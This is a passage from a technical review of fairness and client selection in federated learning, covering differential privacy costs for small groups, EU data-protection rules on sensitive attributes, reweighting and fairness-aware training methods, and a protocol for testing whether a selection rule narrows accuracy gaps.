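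An operator can often report a smaller ε by using privacy amplification: if a client had only a small chance of being selected, an attacker can't be sure that its data were used at all. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, use a formula for this when a client trains on a random part of its data. It also applies when the server takes a random sample of clients:

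ε with sampling = ln(1 + r × (e^ε − 1))

Here r is the chance of selection. A round with an ε of 1 results in a privacy loss of 0.017 if r is 1% and 0.066 if r is 4%, so oversampling a group makes its privacy loss per round about four times as large.

The formula applies only if phones are drawn at random and the attacker can't see which were drawn. It therefore doesn't apply against a server that sees who takes part, or to a phone that is certain to be selected because it has the highest loss or the fastest processor. Even a random draw isn't enough if an attacker can tell which few phones were available. The table above avoids these problems by counting actual turns.

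With a rule based on loss, however, the list of selected clients also depends on private data, and that leak needs its own protection.

An operator could keep the minority's ε at 1.5 by doubling the noise. Each turn would then add 0.0025 to ρ, so 16 turns would add as much as four did before, but the shared model would be noisier for everyone. Enrolling more members of the minority is better where possible. If four times as many people share the turns, each still takes only four.

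Extra turns have another drawback when each client adds its own noise. Xu and colleagues show that to stay within a fixed privacy budget, a client has to increase the variance of its noise in proportion to its number of turns. A client that takes sixteen turns instead of four has more influence on the model, but it needs four times the variance, so the average of its updates is just as noisy.

Xu and colleagues' selection rule favours clients that accept a larger ε, because their updates contain less noise. It raised test accuracy by up to 10% on CIFAR-10. They note that a patient with a sensitive medical condition might want strict privacy. If many such patients choose a small ε, the rule will select them less often, and the model may become worse for people with that condition.

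### Whether the noise hurts small groups

The same amount of noise distorts a small group's figures more than a large group's. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) proposes a method for organisations that each hold many people's records. The method estimates how the correct answer depends on a person's other data, separately for each group, and adds noise to those estimates in inverse proportion to the group's number of records. If a hospital has records for 1,000 men and 50 women, the noise is 20 times as large for women. Ordinary sampling error would be only about 4.5 times as large, so the noise added for privacy makes the inequality worse.

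Their method reduces SPD by giving each group a different threshold:

threshold for a group = 0.5 ± τ / (2 × the group's share of the population)

The number τ controls how far the correction raises the threshold for the group that gets more positive predictions and lowers it for the other. Suppose the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the larger one gets more positive predictions, and τ is 0.08. The thresholds are then 0.55 and 0.30. If noise shifts τ by 0.02, the larger group's threshold moves by 0.0125 and the smaller group's by 0.05. Xue and Yu prove that this private correction for fairness adds its own error, on top of the error that privacy and fairness each add separately.

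Experiments give mixed results. Xue and Yu cite studies from 2019 and 2022 in which differential privacy made models less fair. Pentyala and colleagues found that it could reduce or increase bias. In the experiment with adverts, adding noise reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.089 to 0.070. But the implied rates fell from 5% to 1% for one group and from 14% to 8% for the other, so the group that was already worse off suffered a large loss despite the smaller gap.

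With the film ratings, noise reduced the gap from 0.081 to 0.026. The implied true positive rates are above 90% for both groups, yet accuracy was only 58.3%, so the model probably predicted a positive outcome for most people. Neither result is good evidence that noise makes a model fairer in any useful sense. An operator should compare each group's rates with and without noise.

Repeating a small group's data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Federated Learning Meets Fairness and Differential Privacy*, Padala, Damle and Gujar (2021) had each client train a fair model and share only a differentially private copy. They duplicated records, especially from minorities, to give clients equal amounts of data. But if someone's record appears twice, a guarantee of ε per record becomes up to 2ε for that person, which is the same problem as giving a phone extra turns.

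### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the collection of sensitive attributes in some circumstances, although Padala and colleagues write that it prevents this. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, generally prohibits using data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership. It also covers health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used for identification. The exceptions, listed in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, include explicit consent and substantial public interest.

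The list of special categories in *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, doesn't include sex or age. A quota based on either therefore avoids the GDPR's prohibition on processing special category data, although the GDPR's other rules still apply. If the operator uses a proxy to infer ethnicity, the prohibition might still apply, since it covers data that reveal ethnic origin.

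The EU's AI Act provides a more specific legal basis. Until July 2026, it let only providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a. This also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that use AI systems. For these newly covered cases, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

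- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example through pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
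- Its records explain why it needed this data.

The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The Council and the Parliament made the test stricter. The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, but Article 4a is already in force. It allows, but does not require, organisations outside the high-risk rules to look for bias.

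The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position includes safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. Negotiations couldn't begin until the Parliament agreed its own position, so the existing Article 9 still applied in December 2026.

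Article 4a doesn't mention device selection. The operator of a health app that misses more illness in one ethnic group seems to have a good case for using ethnicity data to correct the problem. The case is weaker for a keyboard that is slightly less accurate for some users, because the harm may not be serious enough. An operator that wants a diverse cohort as a precaution, without having found any bias, would also struggle to show that it strictly needs the data.

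The condition about other parties could also be a problem for PrivFairFL. Its protection is strongest when independent organisations run the servers, because they are unlikely to cooperate. But Article 4a doesn't specify whether sending an organisation numbers that it can't read on its own counts as giving it the data.

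## Weighting, lighter training and fairness objectives as alternatives

No selection rule, not even a quota, can include a phone that the operator never enrolled. Instead of changing how phones are selected, an operator can give some updates more weight, make training light enough for weaker phones, or change the objective that training minimises.

An operator can leave device selection unchanged and instead give some updates more weight than others, make training light enough for weaker phones, or change the objective that training minimises.

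### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) comes from survey research. If a pollster reaches one in ten young people and one in five older people, each young respondent counts ten times and each older one five times, so that each group counts in proportion to its size in the population. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) applies this weighting to both enrolment and participation.

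Morishita estimates the two probabilities separately, for example with logistic regression, and multiplies them to get the client's inclusion probability. The enrolment estimate uses only traits that a client has before training starts, such as its device type and region. A single model of both stages might use a phone's recent battery levels to predict whether it enrolled months earlier.

The resulting method, FedIPW, divides each update by this probability:

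FedIPW update = (1/N) × Σ Δ_i / p_i, summed over the clients i whose updates arrive

Here Δ_i is client i's update, p_i is its inclusion probability, and N is the number of clients in the served population, including those that never enrolled.

Take the earlier app with a million users, which enrols 90% of its 700,000 newer phones and 50% of its 300,000 older ones. In any round, an enrolled newer phone has a 0.2% chance of contributing and an enrolled older phone a 0.1% chance. The server then gets updates from 1,260 newer phones and 150 older ones on average. If newer phones send the value 2 for some parameter and older phones send 7, the average over all million phones would be 3.5. The last column divides by the total weight to make the rows comparable:

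| Correction | Weight of a newer phone | Weight of an older phone | Older phones' share of the weight | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10.6% | 2.53 |
| Participation only | 500 | 1,000 | 19.2% | 2.96 |
| Enrolment and participation | 556 | 2,000 | 30% | 3.50 |

Correcting for participation alone gives older phones the share they have among enrolled phones. The full correction recovers the average for everyone the app serves.

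This works under two assumptions. First, every relevant kind of client must have some chance of inclusion. If the operator enrols no phones with less than 2 GB of memory, their probability of inclusion is zero, so there are no updates from them to weight. Second, the recorded traits must explain who is included, so that among clients with the same traits, those that train send the same updates, on average, as the others would have sent. Otherwise FedIPW, like a quota, uses the people it can reach to represent people who differ from them.

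Even with perfect weights, FedIPW's objective is to minimize the average loss over the population. In the earlier two-group example, minimizing that average left the minority's loss at 16 times the majority's.

### When only population totals are known

To estimate enrolment probabilities, an operator needs to know the traits of individual clients that never enrolled. It may have only totals, from product statistics or a census. Morishita suggests calibration for this case, which means choosing weights q_i for the enrolled clients so that

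Σ q_i = 1 and Σ q_i × b(Z_i) = μ_b

Z_i stands for the client's traits, b selects the traits to match (coded, for example, as 1 for an older phone and 0 for a newer one), and μ_b is their known population average. In the example, each enrolled older phone gets 1.8 times the weight of an enrolled newer one, which brings older phones to 30% of the total weight. The server still divides each update by the client's probability of participating.

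With one trait, calibration gives the same result as the full correction. With several traits, it can match the share of older phones and the share of rural users without matching the share of rural users with older phones. It also needs some enrolled clients of each kind, because if a region has none, no weights can match its share. Morishita expects calibration to remove only part of the bias in practice.

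### The error that more training cannot remove

Morishita also worked out what happens when the weights are wrong. After R rounds, the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most roughly

V/(μR) + h₀ e^(−cR) + ε² G²/μ

The first two terms shrink as training goes on, but the third does not, because it doesn't contain R. In the third term, ε is the largest relative error in any client's weight, G measures how differently the clients' data pull on the model, and μ describes how sharply the average loss curves. Doubling ε quadruples this term, which Morishita calls the bias floor.

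A two-client example in the proof shows where the square comes from. One client's best parameter value is 1 and the other's is −1, so the best compromise is 0. With weights of 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 1, the model settles at 0.2, and with weights of 1.4 and 0.6 it settles at 0.4. If each client's loss is half the squared distance from its best value, the excess loss is 0.02 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so doubling the change in weights quadruples the excess loss.

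A method that corrects participation perfectly but ignores enrolment has this problem, because each client's weight is still wrong by a factor equal to its enrolment probability. With enrolment rates of 90% and 50%, ε is 0.5. That overstates the harm, which depends on how much enrolment differs between kinds of client. If every client had a 50% chance of enrolling, ε would also be 0.5, but the relative weights would be right and the model would settle in the right place. The theorem also requires bowl-shaped losses and a fairly small ε, so it is more useful as a warning than for predicting the error of a phone keyboard.

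Morishita's experiments used synthetic clients that trained a logistic regression and whose traits affected both their data and their chance of selection. Ordinary Federated Averaging settled at a clearly higher population loss than FedIPW, with participation-only weighting in between. As Morishita made enrolment more uneven, both weaker methods got worse, while FedIPW stayed close to a version that used the true probabilities. Calibration closed much of the remaining gap when the population totals were exact, but became unreliable when they were very noisy.

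These results confirm the theory under conditions designed to meet its assumptions. Morishita points out that calibration's success is unsurprising here, because the traits that drive enrolment also explain much of the difference in clients' data. The outcome measured was average loss over the population, so the results don't show whether a gap between groups narrowed.

### People who opt out because the model serves them badly

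Recorded traits may not explain who is missing if people refuse to take part because of the data itself. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) considers users who opt out because the model's predictions are poor for them. Their phones may look like everyone else's in the operator's logs, so weights based on device and region would not correct for their absence.

FLOSS uses users' reported satisfaction to estimate π, the probability that a user responds. It then draws clients from the willing ones with odds proportional to 1/π, which applies inverse-probability weighting through selection. Suppose half the users are satisfied and 80% of them take part, while only 20% of the dissatisfied half do. The server would draw each dissatisfied volunteer four times as often as each satisfied one, so the two halves would supply equal numbers of updates. The dissatisfied volunteers would also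 lose more privacy because they would be drawn more often.

Some people won't answer the satisfaction question either. To handle this, Goetze and colleagues need a "shadow variable", a recorded trait that is related to satisfaction but doesn't affect whether someone responds once satisfaction and the other traits are known. They suggest processing power. That seems a doubtful choice for phones, because slow processors cause missed deadlines, one of the kinds of missing data FLOSS is meant to correct.

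In a small simulation with a binary classification task, adding more clients didn't improve accuracy unless the server corrected for the opt-outs. With the correction, accuracy approached its level when nobody opted out. Goetze and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

*Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (2026) studies organisations whose records have missing values and identifies conditions under which using only the complete records is preferable to inverse probability weighting (IPW). Where weighting is necessary, it combines several candidate models of which values are missing, and the estimate remains valid if at least one of them is right at each site. Adding many overlapping candidates makes the estimate worse.

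### Correcting for turns that depend on earlier turns

Many operators make a client wait a minimum number of rounds between turns, because this helps with differential privacy. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* that the wait also evens out participation. If there are four clients, one is chosen per round and the wait is two rounds, only two clients are eligible each time, so the more available ones can't dominate. With a wait of three rounds, the clients take turns.

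A long wait can leave too few eligible clients and slow training down. With a shorter one, Sun and colleagues proved that Federated Averaging keeps a lasting error, which grows with the square of the distance between the clients' actual shares of turns and equal shares. Their correction has each client count its own turns and multiply its training steps by

average number of turns per client so far / this client's turns so far

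If clients have had ten turns on average, a client that has had 20 turns halves its steps, and one that has had five turns doubles them. The server doesn't need to know in advance how available each client is.

In tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits, with 100 clients in 20 groups whose availability differed by a factor of up to 89, the corrected method reached about the same loss as uniform sampling. But it does little for a phone that trains a model only once, because the multiplier on a first turn depends only on the round number. It is the same for a phone that is nearly always available and one that almost never is. Like FedIPW, the method requires every client to have some chance of taking part.

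### Making training light enough for weak phones

Lighter training can bring in phones that weighting can't represent. Memory is a particular problem for recommenders, which store a table with a row of numbers for every item they might recommend. With a large catalogue, this table can take several gigabytes. *Heterogeneous Federated Collaborative Filtering Using FAIR* (Desai, Meisburger and colleagues, 2023) describes the operator's usual choice between losing the data on phones that can't hold the model and giving everyone a smaller, less accurate model.

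Their method, FAIR, lets each phone train a version that fits its memory, while the server keeps the full model. A hash function, which assigns numbers to storage slots in a repeatable but random-looking way, makes several parameters share one slot. Suppose the full model has six parameters with the values 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and a phone has room for three:

1. The hash function pairs 2 with 8, 4 with 10 and 6 with 12. The server sends the averages, 5, 7 and 9.
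2. The phone trains these three values. Suppose the first rises from 5 to 6.
3. The server expands the result to full size by using 6 for both parameters in that pair, then averages it with the models from other phones.

The phone can't move two paired parameters in opposite directions. If one belongs to a film the phone's owner loves and the other to a film the owner hates, the two preferences partly cancel out. Owners of low-memory phones therefore contribute, but with less precision than others. The server draws a new hash function each round, which should keep the same two items from always sharing a slot.

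Desai and colleagues report that FAIR produced better models than excluding weak devices or shrinking the model for everyone. It also outperformed HeteroFL, which gives weak devices a slice of each weight matrix, and FedHM, which approximates each matrix with smaller ones. Those two methods can shrink a table with 64 numbers per item by at most a factor of 64, a limit FAIR doesn't have.

FAIR saves memory but not computation, so a phone with a slow processor can still miss the deadline. Google's redesign avoids both the memory and processor limits of phones by moving training to protected servers. Lighter training directly addresses the harm that Meta measured when it left out low-end devices. But even if the model improves overall, the owners of weak phones may benefit less than everyone else, because their updates are the least precise.

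### Training for the worst-served group

All these methods try to recover the model that full participation would give. If that model itself serves one group badly, the operator has to change the training goal. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proposed minimising the loss for the least favourable mix of groups:

min over w of max over λ of Σ λ_k L_k(w)

L_k(w) is the average loss for group k of a model with parameters w. The weights λ_k are at least zero and add up to 1. If any mix is allowed, the worst one puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the goal of training is to minimize the highest group loss. The algorithm alternates between improving the model for the current weights and raising the weights of groups with high losses.

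Mohri and colleagues tested this method on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, with people who have doctorates as one group and everyone else as the other. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5% for people with doctorates and fell from 82.2% to 80.2% for everyone else. The gap narrowed from 12.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but about half of that came from lower accuracy for the larger group. They also point out that the method can't correct bias in the labels, such as when women's recorded salaries are lower because employers discriminated against them.

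The worst mix can contain only groups that take part in training. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) presents a recent method of this kind, which also assumes that the served population is a mixture of the clients' data in unknown proportions. Such methods protect groups that are underrepresented in the training data, but not groups that are missing from it.

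### A live test on Spanish keyboards

The original algorithm needed too many rounds for phones, and phones had to reveal their group. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, a Google team, removed both obstacles. Each phone applies the weight for its own group, and secure aggregation gives the server only the total loss and number of examples for each group. The server then updates the weights:

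new λ_i = λ_i × e^(γ L_i) / Σ λ_j × e^(γ L_j)

If two regions start with equal weights and have losses of 4.0 and 3.8, a γ of 0.5 changes the weights to 52.5% and 47.5%.

Google tried this on real Spanish keyboards, with 1.5 million clients in three regions. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, and accuracy in predicting the next word:

| Training | Argentina | Other Latin American countries | United States |
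|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Averaging | 56.0; 11.9% | 50.5; 11.3% | 44.2; 10.5% |
| Argentine phones only | 55.0; 12.1% | 62.2; 10.2% | 52.8; 9.5% |
| Agnostic method | 53.4; 12.3% | 60.6; 10.2% | 52.2; 9.6% |

Perplexity fell by 5% in Argentina, where it had been highest, but rose by 20% in the other Latin American countries and by 18% in the United States. Ro and colleagues present this as a success because the model improved for Argentina, but the highest perplexity in any region rose from 56.0 to 60.6. A method that minimises the worst region's loss should have prevented that rise, so the weights may not have settled by the end of training.

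The choice of measure also matters. Argentina was already the best-served region by accuracy, and the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served regions widened from 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points. An operator using accuracy would have tried to help American users instead.

The method did better in a simulation with handwritten characters from high-school students and census workers. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% for the students, who had fewer examples, and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% for the census workers.

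### Giving high losses more influence

The q-FFL method, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the operator choose a point between the average and the worst case. It minimises

Σ p_k / (q + 1) × F_k(w)^(q+1)

where F_k is client k's loss and p_k is its share of the data. The effect is to multiply the client's usual influence by its loss raised to the power q. With q = 0 this is the ordinary average, and with a large q the worst-served clients dominate. In the two-group example, a q of 1 moves the model from 0.2 to 0.39, most of the way to the point where both losses are equal.

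Choosing q is awkward. Zhao and Joshi, in *A Dynamic Reweighting Strategy for Fair Federated Learning*, note that the original work used 5 for one dataset and 0.001 for another. Their alternative, DRFL, weights each client's update in proportion to its amount of data and its loss under the previous model. It also selects the clients with the highest losses, much as power-of-choice does. They compared the methods on Adult and on three types of clothing:

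| Method | Doctorate | No doctorate | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Averaging | 65.6% | 83.3% | 70.7% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| q-FFL | 75.7% | 83.4% | 78.5% | 85.0% | 83.2% |
| DRFL | 75.9% | 83.2% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 79.1% |

Here q-FFL raised accuracy for people with doctorates by ten percentage points without making the model worse for anyone else. The setup helped, because one of the 30 clients held all the doctorate data, so a method that uses only clients' losses could act on that group directly. But if every hospital treats both men and women, a hospital's average loss can hide a high loss for women.

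Like selecting for high loss, q-FFL and the agnostic method give more influence to clients or groups whose loss is high because of bad labels.

### Measuring fairness inside the training

FedMinMax, from Papadaki and colleagues, avoids the problem of mixed clients by using the loss of each demographic group over all clients:

min over θ of max over μ of Σ μ_z r_z(θ), with every μ_z at least ε

Here r_z is the loss for group z under a model with parameters θ, and μ_z is the group's weight. The minimum weight ε keeps every group in the training objective, even those on which the model already performs well.

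FairFed, from Ezzeldin and colleagues, changes the weights of clients instead. After each round, it compares the model's EOD on each client's data with its EOD over everyone's data:

new weight of client k = old weight − β × (gap for client k − average gap)

The server then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. Suppose the global EOD is −0.20 and three equally weighted clients have local values of −0.18, −0.25 and −0.50. Their gaps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and with β = 1 their new weights are 44%, 41% and 16%. A client whose own EOD was zero would have a gap of 0.20 and could also lose weight, so FairFed gives more weight to clients whose EOD is close to the global value, not necessarily to the fairest ones. It relies on clients to reduce bias in their own training. Ezzeldin and colleagues found that it produced fairer models than common alternatives, particularly when clients' data differed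 greatly.

FedFACT sets explicit limits. Zhang and colleagues minimise the error rate subject to

|global disparity| ≤ ξ_g and |disparity at client k| ≤ ξ_k for every client

During training, FedFACT penalizes some mistakes more than others, depending on the person's group and the client. For example, the penalty for wrongly refusing a woman a heart check might be 1.3 times the penalty for wrongly refusing a man one. Another version adjusts the finished model's predictions instead of changing the training. Zhang and colleagues report that FedFACT balanced accuracy, local fairness and global fairness better than existing methods on several datasets.

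FedFACT can give each client its own version of the model, which is useful because making a single shared model fair can reduce its accuracy. In *pFedFair*, Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) show that imposing one group-fairness constraint on a shared model lowers accuracy when clients' data differ, and they have each client impose its own constraint instead. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* similarly reports that achieving both local and global fairness reduces accuracy more as the differences between clients' data grow.

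Training for fairness doesn't benefit every client. Corbucci and colleagues tested FedMinMax, adapted to reduce differences in positive predictions, and two other methods on their 20 census clients. All the clients took part in every round, so selection played no role. When a state's data were biased by sex but the federation tried to reduce bias by marital status, or the reverse, joining often increased the state's disparity. Overall, though, targeting marital status reduced both disparities more than targeting sex did.

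FedMinMax gave Utah, South Dakota and Wyoming a model that was both fairer and more accurate than the fair model each trained on its own data. But most states had less disparity with their own fair model, so Corbucci and colleagues advise organisations to train one for comparison before relying on the federation's, though a phone with one owner can't do this.

### How the alternatives compare with selection

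The methods differ most in what they need to know and in whom they can reach:

| Approach | What it needs to know | Whom it can reach | Measured effect on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Each client's group | Available enrolled clients | Probably a few points of accuracy at most |
| Selecting for high loss | Each candidate's loss | Available enrolled clients | Higher worst-group accuracy on most image datasets tested |
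| FedIPW | Traits of absent clients, or population totals | Enrolled clients, standing in for similar absent ones | Lower population loss in synthetic tests; no group gap measured |
| FAIR | Each device's memory | Devices too weak for the full model | Better models overall |
| Agnostic method, FedMinMax | Total loss of each group | Clients that take part | Gaps often narrow, partly by levelling down |
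| q-FFL | Each client's loss | Clients that take part | Ten points for doctorates in one test |
| FairFed, FedFACT | Predictions by group within each client | Mainly organisations | Fairer models, especially with FairFed when clients differ |

Selection and weighting can give a group the same influence on average, but weighting usually adds more random variation. In the FedIPW example, 1,410 phones took part, and the 150 older ones carry 30% of the weight. The average is therefore about as noisy as one from 1,011 equally weighted phones. A quota that filled 30% of the places with older phones would avoid this extra noise.

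The variance formulas from Mohri and colleagues quantify the trade-off between taking a weighted example from every group and drawing groups at random in proportion to their weights. If ten groups have equal weights, taking one example from each is less noisy because no group can be missing. If one of the ten has nearly all the weight, drawing at random is about ten times less noisy for the same amount of computation, because it doesn't waste examples on groups with little weight.

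Large weights can also weaken privacy more than extra turns do. With a fixed amount of noise, ρ grows with the square of the largest effect one client can have on the sum. In the earlier privacy example, four ordinary turns gave a total ρ of 0.04 and an ε of 1.5. A single turn with four times the weight would give a ρ of 0.16 and an ε of 3.1.

Direct comparisons are scarce. Zhao and Joshi's experiment doesn't separate the two approaches, because DRFL uses both. DRFL's accuracy on its worst clothing type was 79.1%, compared with 78.5% for q-FFL, and the two methods had almost identical results for doctorates.

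Ro and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they also trained models only on clients from the group they wanted to help, which is the most extreme form of selection. On the Spanish keyboards, this did slightly worse than the agnostic method in every region. On the handwritten characters, accuracy was higher for students (88.2% compared with 85.7%) but lower for census workers (75.1% compared with 84.9%). A moderate quota might have done better than either method, but they didn't try one. None of the studies described here compared a selection rule with FedIPW on demographic groups whose phones differ in how often they can train.

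## Testing whether a selection rule reduced bias

An operator that wants to know whether a new selection rule narrows a gap between groups has to test the rule on its own model. Comparing the model before and after the change isn't enough, because luck, different tuning or a different set of test phones can also change the gap. This protocol separates those causes:

1. Before training, write down the groups, the measure and the smallest change that would matter.
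2. Train one model with uniform random selection, one with the new rule, and one with uniform selection plus extra weight for the neglected group.
3. Give all three the same number of rounds, the same number of updates per round and the same amount of tuning.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least five random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), using the same seed for all three models in each repeat.
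5. Score the models on the same people, drawn from everyone the model serves.
6. Report each group's accuracy in every run, as well as the gap.

An auditor who can't retrain the model can ask for the records of each step, including the date the operator chose its measure.

### Choosing the measure in advance

A team that tries enough measures of bias will probably find one that changed by chance. Suppose a new selection rule has no effect and the team checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

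Whether a selection rule appears to reduce bias also depends on the groups compared and the baseline. In *FeDa4Fair*, Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025) used data from US states to train models that predict income, with two methods that try to reduce the gap between women and men. Both methods reduced that gap in every state compared with a model the state trained alone. They left a larger racial gap than most states' own models did, but a smaller one overall than ordinary Federated Averaging. The methods could therefore be said to worsen or reduce racial bias, depending on the baseline. For a new selection rule, the natural baseline is uniform selection, which the operator would otherwise use.

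Heilmann and colleagues also looked at which racial group had the largest gap in each state. Under the fairness methods, this was more often "Others", the category that combines small groups in the census data, even though overall racial disparity fell slightly. A team that reports only the largest gap could miss this change, so its plan should name every group it will report.

### Why the test needs a third model

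Suppose older phones supply 15% of the updates under uniform selection and 30% under the new rule. If the gap narrows, the cause might be the larger share or something else about the rule, such as which older phones it picks. The third model uses uniform selection but weights each older phone's update by 2.43, which also gives older phones 30% of the total weight.

If the weighted model narrows the gap as much as the new rule does, the operator doesn't need to change how devices are selected, and can choose between the two methods by comparing their effects on noise and privacy. If only the new rule narrows the gap, selection has an effect that weighting doesn't reproduce. If neither helps, older phones' share of the updates probably wasn't the problem.

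Failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't prove that they work equally well, because the test may have been too small. To test for equivalence, researchers set a margin in advance and call the methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) uses a margin of half a percentage point to compare two ways of combining updates.

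The operator should match the models by the updates the server uses, not the invitations it sends. It should also try the same number of training settings for each model. If it tries twenty learning rates for the new rule and one for uniform selection, the extra tuning could explain the improvement. The three models should train over the same period so that they draw on the same mix of available phones.

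Repeating all these runs on real phones may take too long. Google's old system needed 38 days to train its Japanese keyboard model, so three models with five seeds each would take 570 days if they ran one after another. An operator could run the repeats in simulation and then confirm the result with a single comparison on phones.

### How much a gap varies by chance

Two training runs with the same settings can produce equally accurate models with different gaps between groups. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times to predict income from US census data. The F1 score barely changed between runs, but the average gap between women and men in true and false positive rates varied widely. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples, and very little came from the network's random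 starting parameters. Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the rarest combination of sex and income in the data.

Ganesh and colleagues found that the most recent examples had the most influence. They could change the accuracy for each group by reordering the data for one final pass, without adding or removing examples. They trained on data held in one place, but the cohorts in the last few rounds may have a similar effect in federated learning. A model could then look fair because its final cohorts happened to include many people from the smaller group. Measuring the gap after each of the last several rounds would help reveal this.

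Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the variation within one run as a substitute for repeated runs, which takes less compute. In their tests, the gaps at different points in a single run had almost the same distribution as the gaps at the end of 200 separate runs. This may not work for a selection rule that learns which clients to prefer, like the one Bouzamoucha and colleagues tested on US states. Such a rule could settle on different clients in each run, and a single run wouldn't show that variation.

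Later work found similar variation in federated models. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) trained 400 models for each setting they studied and kept those about as accurate as a baseline model, which together are called a Rashomon set. They then took 50 models from the set for Dutch census data and 50 from the set for US income data. Average accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of the baseline for the Dutch models and 0.4 points for the US models.

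Within each set of 50 models, some treated women and men more evenly than others, and how much the models differed depended on the client. For most of the Dutch clients shown, the fairest model was nearly as accurate as the most accurate one, but for one client it was the least accurate. Accuracy also varied between clients even when the models' average accuracy was similar. On the US data, none of the candidate models stayed within four points of the baseline's accuracy for 90% of clients.

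Heilmann and colleagues plot the gaps without summarising their range, so an operator can't take a margin of error from the study. The spread also reflects more than chance, because the models differed in the number of rounds (from one to ten) and the share of clients per round (from a quarter to all of them), as well as in their starting parameters. An operator that changes the cohort size along with the selection rule could therefore mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

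This variation makes it easy to find a fair-looking model by luck. Suppose uniform selection produces an average gap of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. A team that trains 20 models this way and keeps the fairest will get a gap of about 3.1 points on average, without changing the selection rule.

### Repeating the comparison

Many papers don't include enough runs to rule out luck. *FedAdaVR* (2026) reports that most of its experiments used a single seed because of the amount of computing required. In *FedGPS* (2025), changing the seed altered the starting model and the clients selected, and changed accuracy by two points or more in some settings.

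Fixing the random seed reduces the variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. *BlazeFL* (2026) repeated the same training ten times in Flower, a widely used simulator. The standard deviation in final accuracy was 1.24 points without a fixed seed and 0.18 points with one. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same updates in a different order gives a slightly different total. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* warns that effects below one point are smaller than several of the differences caused by the test software itself.

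Using the same seed for each model in a repeat lets the team compare them within that repeat, which removes some of the shared variation. Suppose the new rule reduces the gap by 2.5, 0.5, 3.0, −0.5 and 2.0 points in five repeats. The average reduction is 1.5 points and the standard deviation, s, is 1.46. The 95% confidence interval is

average ± 2.776 × s / √5 = 1.5 ± 1.8

The rule might therefore do anything from reducing the gap by 3.3 points to increasing it by 0.3. With ten repeats and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would be 0.5 to 2.5 points, which excludes zero. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) uses this formula for five seeds and notes that it assumes the results are roughly normally distributed.

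*MedFL-Stress* (2026) shows that five repeats may be too few to tell methods apart. It compared four methods for outlining brain tumours in scans from several hospitals. q-FedAvg, an algorithm for the q-FFL objective, gave the best result for the worst-served hospital, but its advantage over Federated Averaging could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.436). Every run of every method left a gap between the best-served and worst-served hospitals.

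### How many people to test

The people in the test are another source of chance variation. Suppose accuracy is about 80% for both groups and the operator wants to detect a 2-point change in the gap between them. That change depends on four accuracies, one for each group under each model. If each comes from a separate sample of people, the number of predictions needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × p(1 − p) / d²

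Here p is the accuracy and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.02, n is about 12,500. If each person supplies one prediction, each group needs about 25,000 people for the two models. Detecting a 1-point change takes four times as many.

Scoring both models on the same people reduces these numbers. When both models are right about someone, or both are wrong, that person doesn't affect the comparison. The calculation then depends on q, the share of people for whom exactly one model is right:

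n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2q / d²

| Share for whom only one model is right | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 32% (the models' mistakes are unrelated) | 12,500 |
| 10% | 3,900 |
| 5% | 2,000 |

Two versions of a keyboard model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a few thousand people per group may be enough. A small pilot can estimate q.

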